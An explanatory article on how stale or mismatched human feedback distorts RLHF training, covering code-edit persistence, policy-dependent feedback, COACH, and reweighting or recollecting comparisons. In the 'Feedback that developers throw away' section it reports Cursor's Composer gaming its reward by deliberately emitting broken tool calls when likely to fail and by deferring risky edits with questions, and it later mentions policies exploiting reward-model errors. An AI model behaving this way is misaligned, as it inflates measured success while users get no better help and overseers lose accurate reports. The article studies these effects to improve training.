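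To work out what a late complaint refers to, a company must store the whole branch of the conversation, with an identifier for each answer and for the model version that wrote it. The version may change within a conversation if the user comes back a week later. Letting users highlight the sentence they object to would help more than guessing. Comparisons by paid labellers also need the conversation history. As Lambert explains, labellers usually judge only the final turn of a conversation, but when they judge every turn, the conversation continues from the answer they chose. Their judgement of the third turn therefore makes sense only alongside their first two choices.

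### Code that users accept and then rewrite

Programmers who use AI assistants give feedback each time they accept or reject suggested code. Acceptance is weak evidence of approval because people often accept code to try it. If a programmer accepts 20 lines, runs them, sees an error and deletes 18 of them ten minutes later, the recorded acceptance still looks like approval.

A persistence measure records how much of the code remains later. In this example it would be 2/20, or 10%, which is much closer to what the programmer thought. But suppose the 20 lines correctly show a shop's prices in pounds, and the next day the owner decides to sell in euros. If the programmer rewrites 18 lines to make that change, persistence is again 10%, which underrates the model because its code was correct. The measure can also overrate a model, since faulty code may survive for months in a part of the program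 that nobody uses.

Checking the code sooner leaves less time for plans to change, but bugs also have less time to appear. It is better to keep the original request, the code as suggested, the code as accepted, and the later rewrite with its stated reason. A rewrite described as "switch to euros" reflects a change of plan, so it shouldn't count against the model.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses persistence to evaluate its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains the model on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests whether it has got worse, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

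Users usually react to a suggested edit within an hour, so most feedback arrives while the version that made the edit is still in service. If a version stays in service for five hours and use is steady, only edits from its last hour, at most about a fifth of the total, should get their feedback after a newer version has replaced it. Jackson and colleagues want to train on data from the current version because older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. They expect models to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Much more of the feedback would then arrive after the version had changed.

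In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time, Composer's edits persisted 2.28% more often after this training, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't specify how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. The test handles changed requirements well, because shop owners are as likely to switch to euros in one group as in the other. But when developers use one programmer's reaction to a single edit as a reward, a change of plan still looks like a mistake, and they need large batches for such errors to average out.

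### Feedback that developers throw away

Discarding feedback can teach a model bad behaviour, even when discarding it seems cautious because nobody can tell what it refers to. Cursor saw this with its model Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands and sometimes writes a tool call that doesn't work. The developers originally left these examples out of the training data. Composer then learned to write broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it was never penalised for them. The developers fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

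A hypothetical example shows why the habit was rewarded. A model attempts 100 tasks and completes 60, a success rate of 60%. It then learns to turn 30 of its 40 failures into broken calls, which the developers discard. That leaves 60 successes in 70 recorded attempts, so the recorded success rate rises to 86%, though users are no better off.

Composer's rewards for edits had a similar gap. The model couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Some questions are useful, but the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The developers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

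The same danger applies to ratings of changed texts, even if no model learns to exploit it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 chatbot answers are bad, and users edit 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones before rating them. A cautious company discards all the edited answers because it can't tell which text the ratings are for. This removes 120 bad answers and 80 good ones, leaving 800 answers, of which 80 are bad. The share of bad answers appears to fall from 20% to 10%. A new model whose mistakes prompted more editing could look like an improvement.

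Missing feedback doesn't mean the user disliked the answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying an answer as the result of both liking it and bothering to act. A user who likes an answer but closes the window without copying it leaves the same record as one who hated it. Counting unmatched feedback as negative would therefore replace one bias with another.

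Cursor could count broken tool calls as failures because it knew the model had caused them. A company with unmatched ratings usually doesn't know what caused the mismatch. It can at least keep those ratings, mark their target as unknown and report how many there are for each model version. If that number rises sharply after an update, the remaining ratings are no longer a fair sample. The company could then ask people to judge some of the answers whose ratings it set aside. It can also discard less, as Jeong and colleagues did by undoing only the unsupported changes.

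### Ratings of a name

Ratings that give only a model's name, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", go stale sooner the more often the company updates the model. Composer gets a new version every five hours, so a review from Monday morning may describe a model that had been replaced by the afternoon.

Leaderboards show visitors two anonymous answers, ask which is better and rank models by the votes. If a company replaces a model but keeps its name, the leaderboard can combine votes on the old and new models. For example, if the old model wins 45% of its 9,000 votes and an improved one wins 60% of the next 1,000, the combined win rate is 46.5%, and the new model appears to lose more often than it wins. Giving each dated version its own entry avoids this, but the new version starts with few votes, and operators can do it only if the company tells them about the change. Published rules for handling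 the old votes are hard to find.

Operators can't reliably detect a change from the votes either, because votes also depend on how answers appear on the screen. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French Ministry of Culture. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or showed a stored answer all at once. The 265 texts that visitors saw both ways, with no change in wording, won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Visitors also called them superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

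If a leaderboard began to reuse more of one model's answers, that model's results would fall, as if the company had replaced it with a worse one. Stored answers can also outlast the model that wrote them. If the company updates the model after the site has stored an answer, a vote on that answer will count for the new version, although the old one wrote it. To tell these cases apart, the site has to record which version wrote each answer, when it did so, and how the answer appeared to the visitor.

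## Praise and blame that depend on how the learner currently behaves

An old rating can mislead even when a company has stored it with the exact answer and the model version that wrote it. This happens when the rater meant "better than you usually do" rather than "good". A piano teacher may say "well done" to a beginner who plays a scale with two wrong notes, and frown at an advanced pupil who plays it the same way. The teacher has the same aims for both pupils, but the praise partly reflected how the beginner usually plays.

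Researchers call such feedback policy-dependent because it depends on the learner's policy as well as the action being judged. It can go stale as soon as the policy changes. For example, a music teacher would no longer praise the same playing of a scale once the pupil had improved.

### The virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

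After every step, participants moved a slider whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. Each participant watched three walks. The feedback had no effect on the dog, because the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance. It behaved as described in the first two walks, and in the third every dog took the alright route. These are the responses to the first step of the third walk, which was the same in all three groups:

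| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The tests in the last column check whether a group's feedback differed from zero. A Kruskal-Wallis test found a difference among the three groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, only the "bad" group differed from the other two (p < 0.01 for both, after correcting for multiple comparisons).

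People therefore tended to reward the step if it improved on what the dog had done before, and to punish it otherwise. In earlier studies, trainers gave less feedback as a learner improved, but they may just have been tired. Tiredness can't explain the dog results, because all three groups had sat through the same number of walks.

The results don't perfectly fit the "better than usual" reading, which predicts that a dog that stays alright should get about zero and a good dog that gets worse should get the lowest score. Instead, the alright dogs had the lowest mean, although the gap between them and the good dogs may be due to chance. Perhaps participants had already scolded the alright dogs for the detour and were losing patience. Some participants must also have punished the improved dogs, since that group's mean is far below its median.

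These participants knew they were training something, but a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up may not be thinking of it as training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, accepts the finding for human trainers but leaves open whether it extends to other kinds of feedback. Someone used to a weak chatbot may well give five stars to a mediocre answer, but the dog experiment doesn't test that.

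### Advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the policy's average value in that situation, counting each action in proportion to how often the policy chooses it. Suppose a learner has three possible actions, worth 0, 5 and 10:

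| Learner's current behaviour | Average value | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Picks each a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always picks the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action is always worth 5, but it deserves praise while the learner picks the worst action and blame once the learner picks the best, which is worth 10. If developers replay the early praise at that point, they reward an action worse than the one the learner now picks. If this leads the learner to pick the middle action a tenth of the time, the average value of its actions falls from 10 to 9.5.

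Old blame is safer to reuse than old praise, at least while the learner keeps improving and each action's value stays fixed. As the learner's average rises, every action's advantage falls, so an action that was below average stays below it, but one that was above average may not stay above. If an update makes the learner worse, old blame becomes the riskier of the two, because it may fall on an action that is now above average.

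The praise for the best action also shrinks, from +10 to zero, as the learner adopts it. Animal trainers are taught to reduce praise this way. If chatbot users do the same, a drop in thumbs-up ratings after an update could mean people have come to expect good answers.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). In an ordinary actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates whether each turned out better or worse than expected. COACH uses the human trainer as the critic. After each piece of feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters θ, the numbers that determine how likely each action is:

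change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The symbol π(s, a) stands for the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) for the direction to move the parameters to make it more likely. Dividing by the probability compensates for the learner trying some actions more often than others, and α sets the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the method converges to a policy that small changes can't improve. Trainers can't see the policy's probabilities, so they have to judge what the learner usually does by watching it.

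An older method, TAMER, treats feedback as a measurement of a fixed score for each action, learns to predict the scores and picks the highest-scoring action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can fail on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. One reward was less than the large total TAMER had learned to predict, so it lowered the score for staying still. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive feedback strengthens the action.

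The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. It learned only three of them with TAMER, failing at the two that the trainer taught by combining simpler behaviours. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so an ordinary user might get worse results.

Another comparison of the methods used a simulated grid, where a program gave the feedback. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve in 29% of trials. When the program instead rewarded correct actions regardless of the learner's habits, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

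*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows another limitation of COACH. The algorithm gives distant rewards the same weight as immediate ones, so it can settle on a poor policy when the trainer's feedback is an immediate reward or a simple right-or-wrong signal. The paper proves that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with both of these and with advantage feedback. This helps when developers don't know what kind of feedback a trainer will give, but it doesn't make old advantage feedback safe to reuse, because the proof assumes that the feedback is about the current policy.

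### Correcting for reaction time

People usually react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more choices before the trainer reacted. If the software attached the praise to the latest action, it might reward a turn that the trainer hadn't yet seen.

COACH corrects for this by attaching feedback to an earlier action, in this case the one taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, before the feedback. It also applies the feedback to older actions, with a weight that shrinks by 5% per step for ordinary praise and blame. An action taken 0.8 seconds before the feedback, 18 steps further back, still gets about 40% of the full weight. For an especially strong reward, the weight shrinks by only 0.01% per step, so that a trainer can reward a long sequence of actions.

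A fixed correction is only approximate, because reaction times vary. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated trainers whose feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. They found that feedback could harm learning if the software ignored the delay. Their method worked even though it wrongly assumed that all three delays were equally likely, so a rough estimate of the delays may be good enough.

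Correcting for a trainer's reaction time identifies the action the trainer meant to judge, but it doesn't help if the software reuses the feedback after the policy has changed.

### Replaying old feedback

Human feedback is scarce, so developers have good reason to reuse it. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) reused it in Deep COACH, a version of COACH for neural networks described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They trained characters in the video game Minecraft to walk to a gold block or patrol the edge of a room, using fewer than 100 pieces of feedback over 10 to 15 minutes. The software stored each piece of feedback as +1 or −1, together with the actions leading up to it, and kept reusing these records for training.

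The researchers recognised that the stored actions came from earlier policies. The software therefore recorded how likely each action was when the character took it, and multiplied its later influence by

probability under the current policy / probability at the time

Importance weighting adjusts for how often the policy chooses an action, but it doesn't change the original praise or blame. Suppose a learner picks the worst of three actions 90% of the time and the middle one 10% of the time, and gets +1 for choosing the middle one. Later it picks the best action 95% of the time and the middle one 5% of the time. The ratio of the middle action's new probability to its old one is 0.05/0.10, so the old praise counts half as much. But the middle action's advantage has fallen from +4.5 to −4.75, so the update still makes that action more likely when it should make it less likely.

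Deep COACH nevertheless learned both tasks. In the gold-block task, most of the feedback was blame for early mistakes, and such blame usually stays valid as a learner improves. In the patrol task, the character sometimes cut through the middle of the room late in training, but it usually recovered after a few more updates. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to updates from the stored feedback that made the character briefly forget what it had learned. Stale praise could have contributed, but they didn't test for it.

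Developers can't correct stale praise by subtracting the learner's new average performance, because a +1 doesn't measure how good the action was. They could limit how long they keep praise, or ask the trainer to judge the action again.

### Do comparisons avoid the problem?

In each row of the table of advantages, the best action is 5 ahead of the middle one. The learner's average affects both actions equally, so it cancels out when a judge compares them:

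A(s, a) − A(s, b) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, use this kind of cancellation to correct numerical ratings. In data from 50 people who had continuously rated learners playing three simple games, they found that the same person often gave very different scores to similar stretches of play. They suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the learner to head straight for its goal. Their plots don't show when people gave each score, so some of the variation may come from carelessness.

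Their remedy is to compare only ratings given within the same five seconds, when the person's expectations should hardly have changed. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. They count a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range. Learners trained on these comparisons did better than those trained on the raw scores if the original feedback was good. Combining comparisons from many people made the method more robust.

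A direct choice between two complete texts also avoids most of the problem, because replacing the model doesn't change which text is better. But as with Amazon's old translation corrections, the new model may already write better than both, and a reward model trained on such choices may score the new model's texts inaccurately.

Comparisons are less reliable when they concern only part of a longer task. The value Q(s, a) depends on what the learner does after the action, and a better policy may earn more after the same action. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two states. The second state looks better in data from a poor policy, where it scores +10, but the first looks better in data from the best policy, where it scores +20.

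Suppose a robot can repair a shelf with a drill or a screwdriver. The screwdriver gives a result worth 10 however skilled the robot is. The drill gives a skilled robot a result worth 20, but a clumsy robot ruins the shelf with it and gets 0. A judge would be right to prefer the screwdriver when watching the clumsy robot and the drill when watching the skilled one.

If nobody records which robot produced each attempt, the drill appears to work only some of the time. When three-quarters of the attempts come from the clumsy robot, the drill's average is 5, and training favours the screwdriver even for a robot skilled enough to use the drill. Cho and colleagues call this error likelihood mismatch, because the software treats a difference between policies as luck.

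### Labelling each attempt with its policy

Their solution, policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), is to store each attempt with the policy that produced it and to score attempts by regret. The regret of an action is the value that the best policy would expect from that situation, minus the value of taking the action and then continuing with the policy that actually took it. In the shelf example, the best policy expects 20:

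| Robot | Tool | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | Drill | 0 | 20 |
| Clumsy | Screwdriver | 10 | 10 |
| Skilled | Drill | 20 | 0 |
| Skilled | Screwdriver | 10 | 10 |

The clumsy robot has less regret with the screwdriver and the skilled robot has less with the drill, so the two judges no longer appear to contradict each other. An earlier method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), scores every action as if the best policy took over afterwards, so it would rank the drill first for both robots and treat the comparison about the clumsy robot as a mistake.

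PPL puts regret into the Bradley-Terry formula, with R standing for an attempt's total regret:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A)))

Developers don't usually know the values needed to calculate regret directly. Cho and colleagues prove that, for policies that also keep some randomness in their choices, they can calculate it from probabilities instead:

regret = α × (D − log π*(a))

Here α is a constant that sets how much randomness the best policy keeps, π*(a) is the probability that the best policy takes the action, and D measures how far the later choices of the policy that acted differ from those of the best policy. Training substitutes the policy being learned for the best policy, which moves the learned policy towards the policies that produced the preferred attempts and away from those that produced the rejected ones.

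The researchers tested PPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks. One of their datasets mixed attempts by policies that succeeded about 20% and about 50% of the time, and used each attempt in only one comparison. The table gives the success rates after training on it, including those of P-IQL, a larger system that first learns a reward model and doesn't use policy labels:

| Task | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
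|---|---|---|---|
| Picking an object from a bin | 18.0% | 48.0% | 83.8% |
| Pressing a button | 50.8% | 71.0% | 83.5% |
| Opening a door | 18.5% | 44.1% | 34.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 32.1% | 47.5% | 60.8% |
| Sliding a plate | 67.3% | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 55.5% | 64.3% | 63.3% |

PPL beat CPL on all six tasks, but P-IQL beat PPL on three of them, two by a point or less. Across the researchers' four datasets, PPL had the highest success rate in 14 of 24 cases. On data from CPL's inventors, PPL and CPL did about equally well, so the large gains depend on the data.

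A further test isolated the effect of the policy labels by replacing the true ones with a guess that each policy had been certain to take the actions it took. This made little difference when the attempts came from similar policies, but performance fell substantially when they came from a mixture. Policy labels therefore seem most useful for data gathered over several versions of a model.

However, a program made all the comparisons, and it chose the attempt with less estimated regret, which is what PPL assumes a judge does. Real people may judge differently, although *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites 2022 research in which regret predicted people's choices better than the total reward earned during the part they saw. *SP3O* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that judges understand only what tends to happen under the policy they are watching.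 Under that assumption too, a comparison could change with the policy.

Developers can easily record which policy produced each attempt when they run the robot themselves. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues compared attempts by the latest policy with attempts by one chosen at random from the previous 25. The two attempts in a pair can then come from different versions, so each needs its own version label.

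### Single answers and longer conversations

Cho and colleagues explain that language models usually learn in a simpler setting than robots do. The prompt and the answer completely determine the result, whereas a robot's surroundings may respond unpredictably. A judge comparing two finished answers therefore can't mistake luck for skill, and neither model has anything left to do. The judge can decide which answer is better without a policy label, though the label is still useful for identifying which model wrote it.

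In longer conversations, how good a reply is can depend on what the model does later. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe, and a chatbot can either give one immediately or first ask about allergies. If the old model tends to ignore the user's answer, people who see the whole conversation will prefer the immediate recipe. A new model that uses the answer well should ask the question, but comparisons made with the old model would train it not to.

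## Comparisons and samples taken from earlier versions of a model

A comparison of two finished answers stays correct when the model changes, but developers still worry about how old their comparisons are and pay for new ones.

Developers use the labels on A and B to train a reward model. It then has to predict how people would judge many thousands of other answers, which the language model writes during training and nobody has read. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like A and B, and the reward model's predictions get worse. The usual result is overoptimisation, where the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the answers, as people would judge it, stalls or falls.

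### Why more of the same data may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this can happen even if developers have unlimited comparisons of the first model's answers. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and the best approximation for one set of answers may not be the best for another.

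Suppose people prefer answers of about 200 words to a certain question, and a simple reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word. The first version of the language model writes answers of 50 to 150 words. People prefer the longer of any two, so the reward model learns to add points for each word, and training then makes the answers longer. Once answers reach 300 to 500 words, people prefer the shorter of any two, but the reward model still gives the longer one a higher score. The old comparisons are all correct, but collecting more like them would not fix this error, because only comparisons of the long answers would teach the reward model to subtract points for each word.

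In general, let θ stand for the reward model's parameters and L_new(θ) for its average error on pairs of answers from the current model. (The error on a pair is −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice.) Let θ_old be the best parameters for the first model's pairs and θ_new the best for the current model's. Then, by definition,

L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new)

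and the two sides are usually equal only at the first step of training, before the model has changed.

The argument depends on the premise that no choice of θ reproduces human judgement exactly. If the simple reward model could also learn a curve that peaks at 200 words, unlimited data from the first model would be enough to learn it. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the first model would occasionally write 400 words, and those rare cases would determine the shape of the curve. The same parameters would then be best for both models. The premise is plausible for real reward models, because people care about many things in a text. But real data is also limited, and a collection of 10,000 pairs may include no long answers. Even a reward model that could learn the right curve would then have to extrapolate to them.

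### Giving old comparisons new weights

Ackermann and colleagues propose to keep the old labels and count each pair according to how likely the current model would be to produce it. The chance that a particular pair enters the data, with A marked as the better answer, is

P(pair) = P(prompt) × π(A) × π(B) × P(the judge prefers A to B)

where π(A) is the probability that the model writes A in reply to the prompt. To estimate the average error on the new model's pairs from the old ones, developers multiply each old pair's error by P_new(pair)/P_old(pair). Changing the model doesn't change the prompts or the judge's preferences, so those terms cancel, leaving the importance weight

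w = [π_new(A) × π_new(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)]

Take two pairs whose answers both had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 under the old model:

| | New probabilities | Product of new | Product of old | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.06 and 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.3 |
| Second pair | 0.06 and 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 6 |

One answer in each pair has become three times as likely, but the second pair counts twenty times as much as the first because the other answer in the first pair has become so rare that the new model would seldom produce the two together.

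The same technique didn't work on old praise in Deep COACH, because the praise had become wrong and a weight couldn't make it negative. Here the labels are still right and only the mix of examples is out of date, so weights can correct the problem as long as the judges' standards haven't changed. If the company has since told its raters to penalise flattery, for example, the preference terms no longer cancel.

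Weighting also makes the results less reliable. Suppose both answers in a pair have 100 words, and training has made every word 5% more likely. Each answer is then about 130 times as likely as before, and the pair's weight is about 17,000. If every word had become 5% less likely, the weight would be about 0.00004. A few pairs with very large weights can determine what the reward model learns, while the others have almost no effect.

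Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error that is proportional to W, the largest weight a pair can have. One of its two terms is

W × C × √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

where N is the number of comparisons, C the largest possible error on one comparison and δ the chance that the limit doesn't hold. If W doubles, developers need four times as many comparisons to keep this term the same.

### What the weighting experiments show

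The researchers first tried the method on a toy problem with a tiny reward model and a policy that chose points on a plane. When they kept the original reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. When they refitted the reward model to weighted data after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer chatbot requests. A large reward model played the part of the human judge, which made it cheap to check the results. They refitted the smaller reward model after every 100,000 training samples, using the original labels throughout. The table gives the share of answers that the judge preferred to a reference answer:

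| Task and model | Standard training | Three rounds with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results. A rival method had the current model write new answers but labelled them automatically instead of using the judge. It reached only 57.1% on summaries with Pythia 1B.

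Most of these large gains may come from a change to the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, rather than from the weights. Since the refitted reward model should be most accurate near the current policy, the method measures distance from that policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, standard training scored 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, while the full method scored 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The weighted reward models therefore added 1.1 points with two rounds and 4.2 with three, on a task where standard training had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs.

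The weights in these experiments were also very close to 1. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues replaced w with w/(0.9 + 0.1w), which can't exceed 10, and raised the result to the power 0.001. This turns the weights of 0.3 and 6 in the example into 0.999 and 1.001. Even a pair that the new model is 10^40 times less likely to write than the old one gets a weight of about 0.91. When the researchers tried powers up to 0.03, the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4% without a clear trend. They used the full weights in the toy problem, so it is better evidence for the theory than the language experiments.

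Developers can calculate a weight only if they know the old model's probability for each answer, so they can't weight comparisons when nobody recorded which model wrote the answers. Weighting also can't supply judgements of answers that the old model never wrote. For example, if all the comparisons are of short answers, weighting them won't show how people judge long ones.

### Collecting new comparisons

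The more expensive option is to have the current model write new answers and ask people to compare them. In theory this should help. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a limit on RLHF's error, and one term in that limit depends on how well the comparisons cover the current policy's answers. Collecting comparisons closer to those answers can shrink this term, though the analysis doesn't specify how many labels to buy.

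Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated collection over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a large reward model judged them in place of people, and the researchers trained a new small reward model and then a new policy. They tried three ways of choosing the training data:

- only the latest comparisons
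- all comparisons from every round
- a sample from every round, the same size as one round's data

All three did much better than a single round. After one round, the judge's scores fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, while after four rounds they stayed positive. Using all the comparisons worked best, partly because there were four times as many of them by the last round, and larger datasets reduce overoptimisation anyway.

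The fixed-size sample is more informative about staleness because old comparisons replaced some of the newest ones without changing the total. It did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. In this experiment, an old comparison was about as useful as a new one once the collection contained some new ones. Developers who discard the comparisons from earlier rounds are probably wasting money.

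The old policies were less worth keeping. The most reliable approach was to restart from the original model each round and train it with the better reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round had already learned to exploit the old reward model's mistakes, and those that did so heavily rarely recovered, even with the new reward model.

Each round of new comparisons narrowed the gap between the small reward model and the judge, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues used a simulated judge and small models, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward model. Larger reward models did better, so the improvements may not level off at the same point for a commercial chatbot.

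### When other models' answers teach more

If fresh comparisons of the current model's answers were always best, developers should avoid training on anything else. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that this depends on the model. They trained three models with DPO, using either pairs of the model's own answers or pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. The same program, PairRM, labelled both sets, so the quality of the judge can't explain the difference. They then trained each model for a second round. The table shows the change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points and corrected for length:

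| Model | First round, own answers | First round, UltraFeedback | Second round after UltraFeedback, own answers | Second round after UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | +9.45 | +3.14 | +12.84 | +0.10 |
| Zephyr 7B | +5.58 | +12.65 | +12.51 | +3.00 |
| Phi-2 | −1.60 | +0.16 | −1.05 | +0.47 |

Llama-3 improved three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on UltraFeedback. Zephyr improved less than half as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback in the first round, but four times as much in the second. Training Phi-2 on its own answers made it slightly worse.

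Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model rarely writes a high-quality answer, so comparing two of its own answers mostly teaches it to prefer one poor answer to another. It needs varied examples that show what people like. A model that has already learned what people like needs high-quality answers instead, and can write them itself.

To test the explanation, the researchers gave Zephyr answers written by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than those in UltraFeedback. These raised Zephyr's score by 5.41 points in the first round, about as much as its own answers did. After a round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.55 points, far more than a second round on UltraFeedback did. Llama-3's answers were off-policy for Zephyr in both rounds, so their usefulness can't depend only on which model wrote them. Even so, Zephyr's own answers raised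 its score by 4 points more than Llama-3's did in the second round.

The researchers also offer a way to choose the data before training. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two answers from the model with each of two from the other collection. If the model's own answers win more than half the time, they recommend training on those. (The paper's formula for this score inverts the ratio, but its procedure and results match the description here.) Before the first round, Llama-3's answers won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The test correctly predicted the better data for all three, and it also worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B.

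The test failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers. Zephyr's answers won 58% of the comparisons, but further training on them added only 5.46 points, while training on UltraFeedback added 8.52. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of the time after a correction for length. But the test was supposed to measure which answers were better, so this explanation implies that its results can be wrong. With a different training method, SLiC-HF, Llama-3's score fell from 28.88 to 12.66 when it was trained on its own answers after a round on UltraFeedback, although the test had recommended using its own answers.

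The results are less relevant to stale feedback than they first seem, because UltraFeedback doesn't contain the models' own older answers. Answers from other models can teach Zephyr something new, since those models may have abilities it lacks. Zephyr's own answers from a month earlier would probably be similar to its current ones but a little worse. The study therefore supports keeping old comparisons whose answers are better or more varied than the current model's, as some of Amazon's human corrections were, but not preferring old data in general.

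Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, trained two multilingual models on pairs of their own answers. They found that the gains required on-policy data, and that using other models' answers reduced the benefit. This fits the two-stage account, since both models had already been through instruction training. But writing new answers continually during training did no better than collecting them once at the start, so for these models the answers didn't have to be completely up to date.

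### Training on samples a few updates old

During the reinforcement learning itself, the model writes answers, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and the developers update the model. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The scores arrive quickly, unlike in Cursor's five-hour cycle, which has to leave time for users to react. Most of the delay comes from writing the answers. The model produces them one token at a time, and in a simple system the processors that finish early sit idle until the longest answer in the batch is finished.

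Asynchronous training avoids this by using some processors to write answers while others update the model. The two jobs also suit different software. In one test in *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a program designed for generating text did so 12 times as fast as a popular training program. The drawback is that the model has changed by the time an answer reaches the trainer. While the current version writes new answers, the trainer uses those from the previous version.

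To measure the effect of this lag, Noukhovitch and colleagues had a model write N batches of summaries at a time, then trained it on one batch after another. With N = 1, every update used fresh summaries, and with N = 64, the last update used summaries that were 63 updates old. Results got worse as N grew, though N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method for RLHF, performed best with fresh summaries but lost much of its performance with old ones. Online DPO, which uses a reward model to pick the better of two newly generated summaries and trains on that preference, was the most robust to old summaries and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with N = 64.

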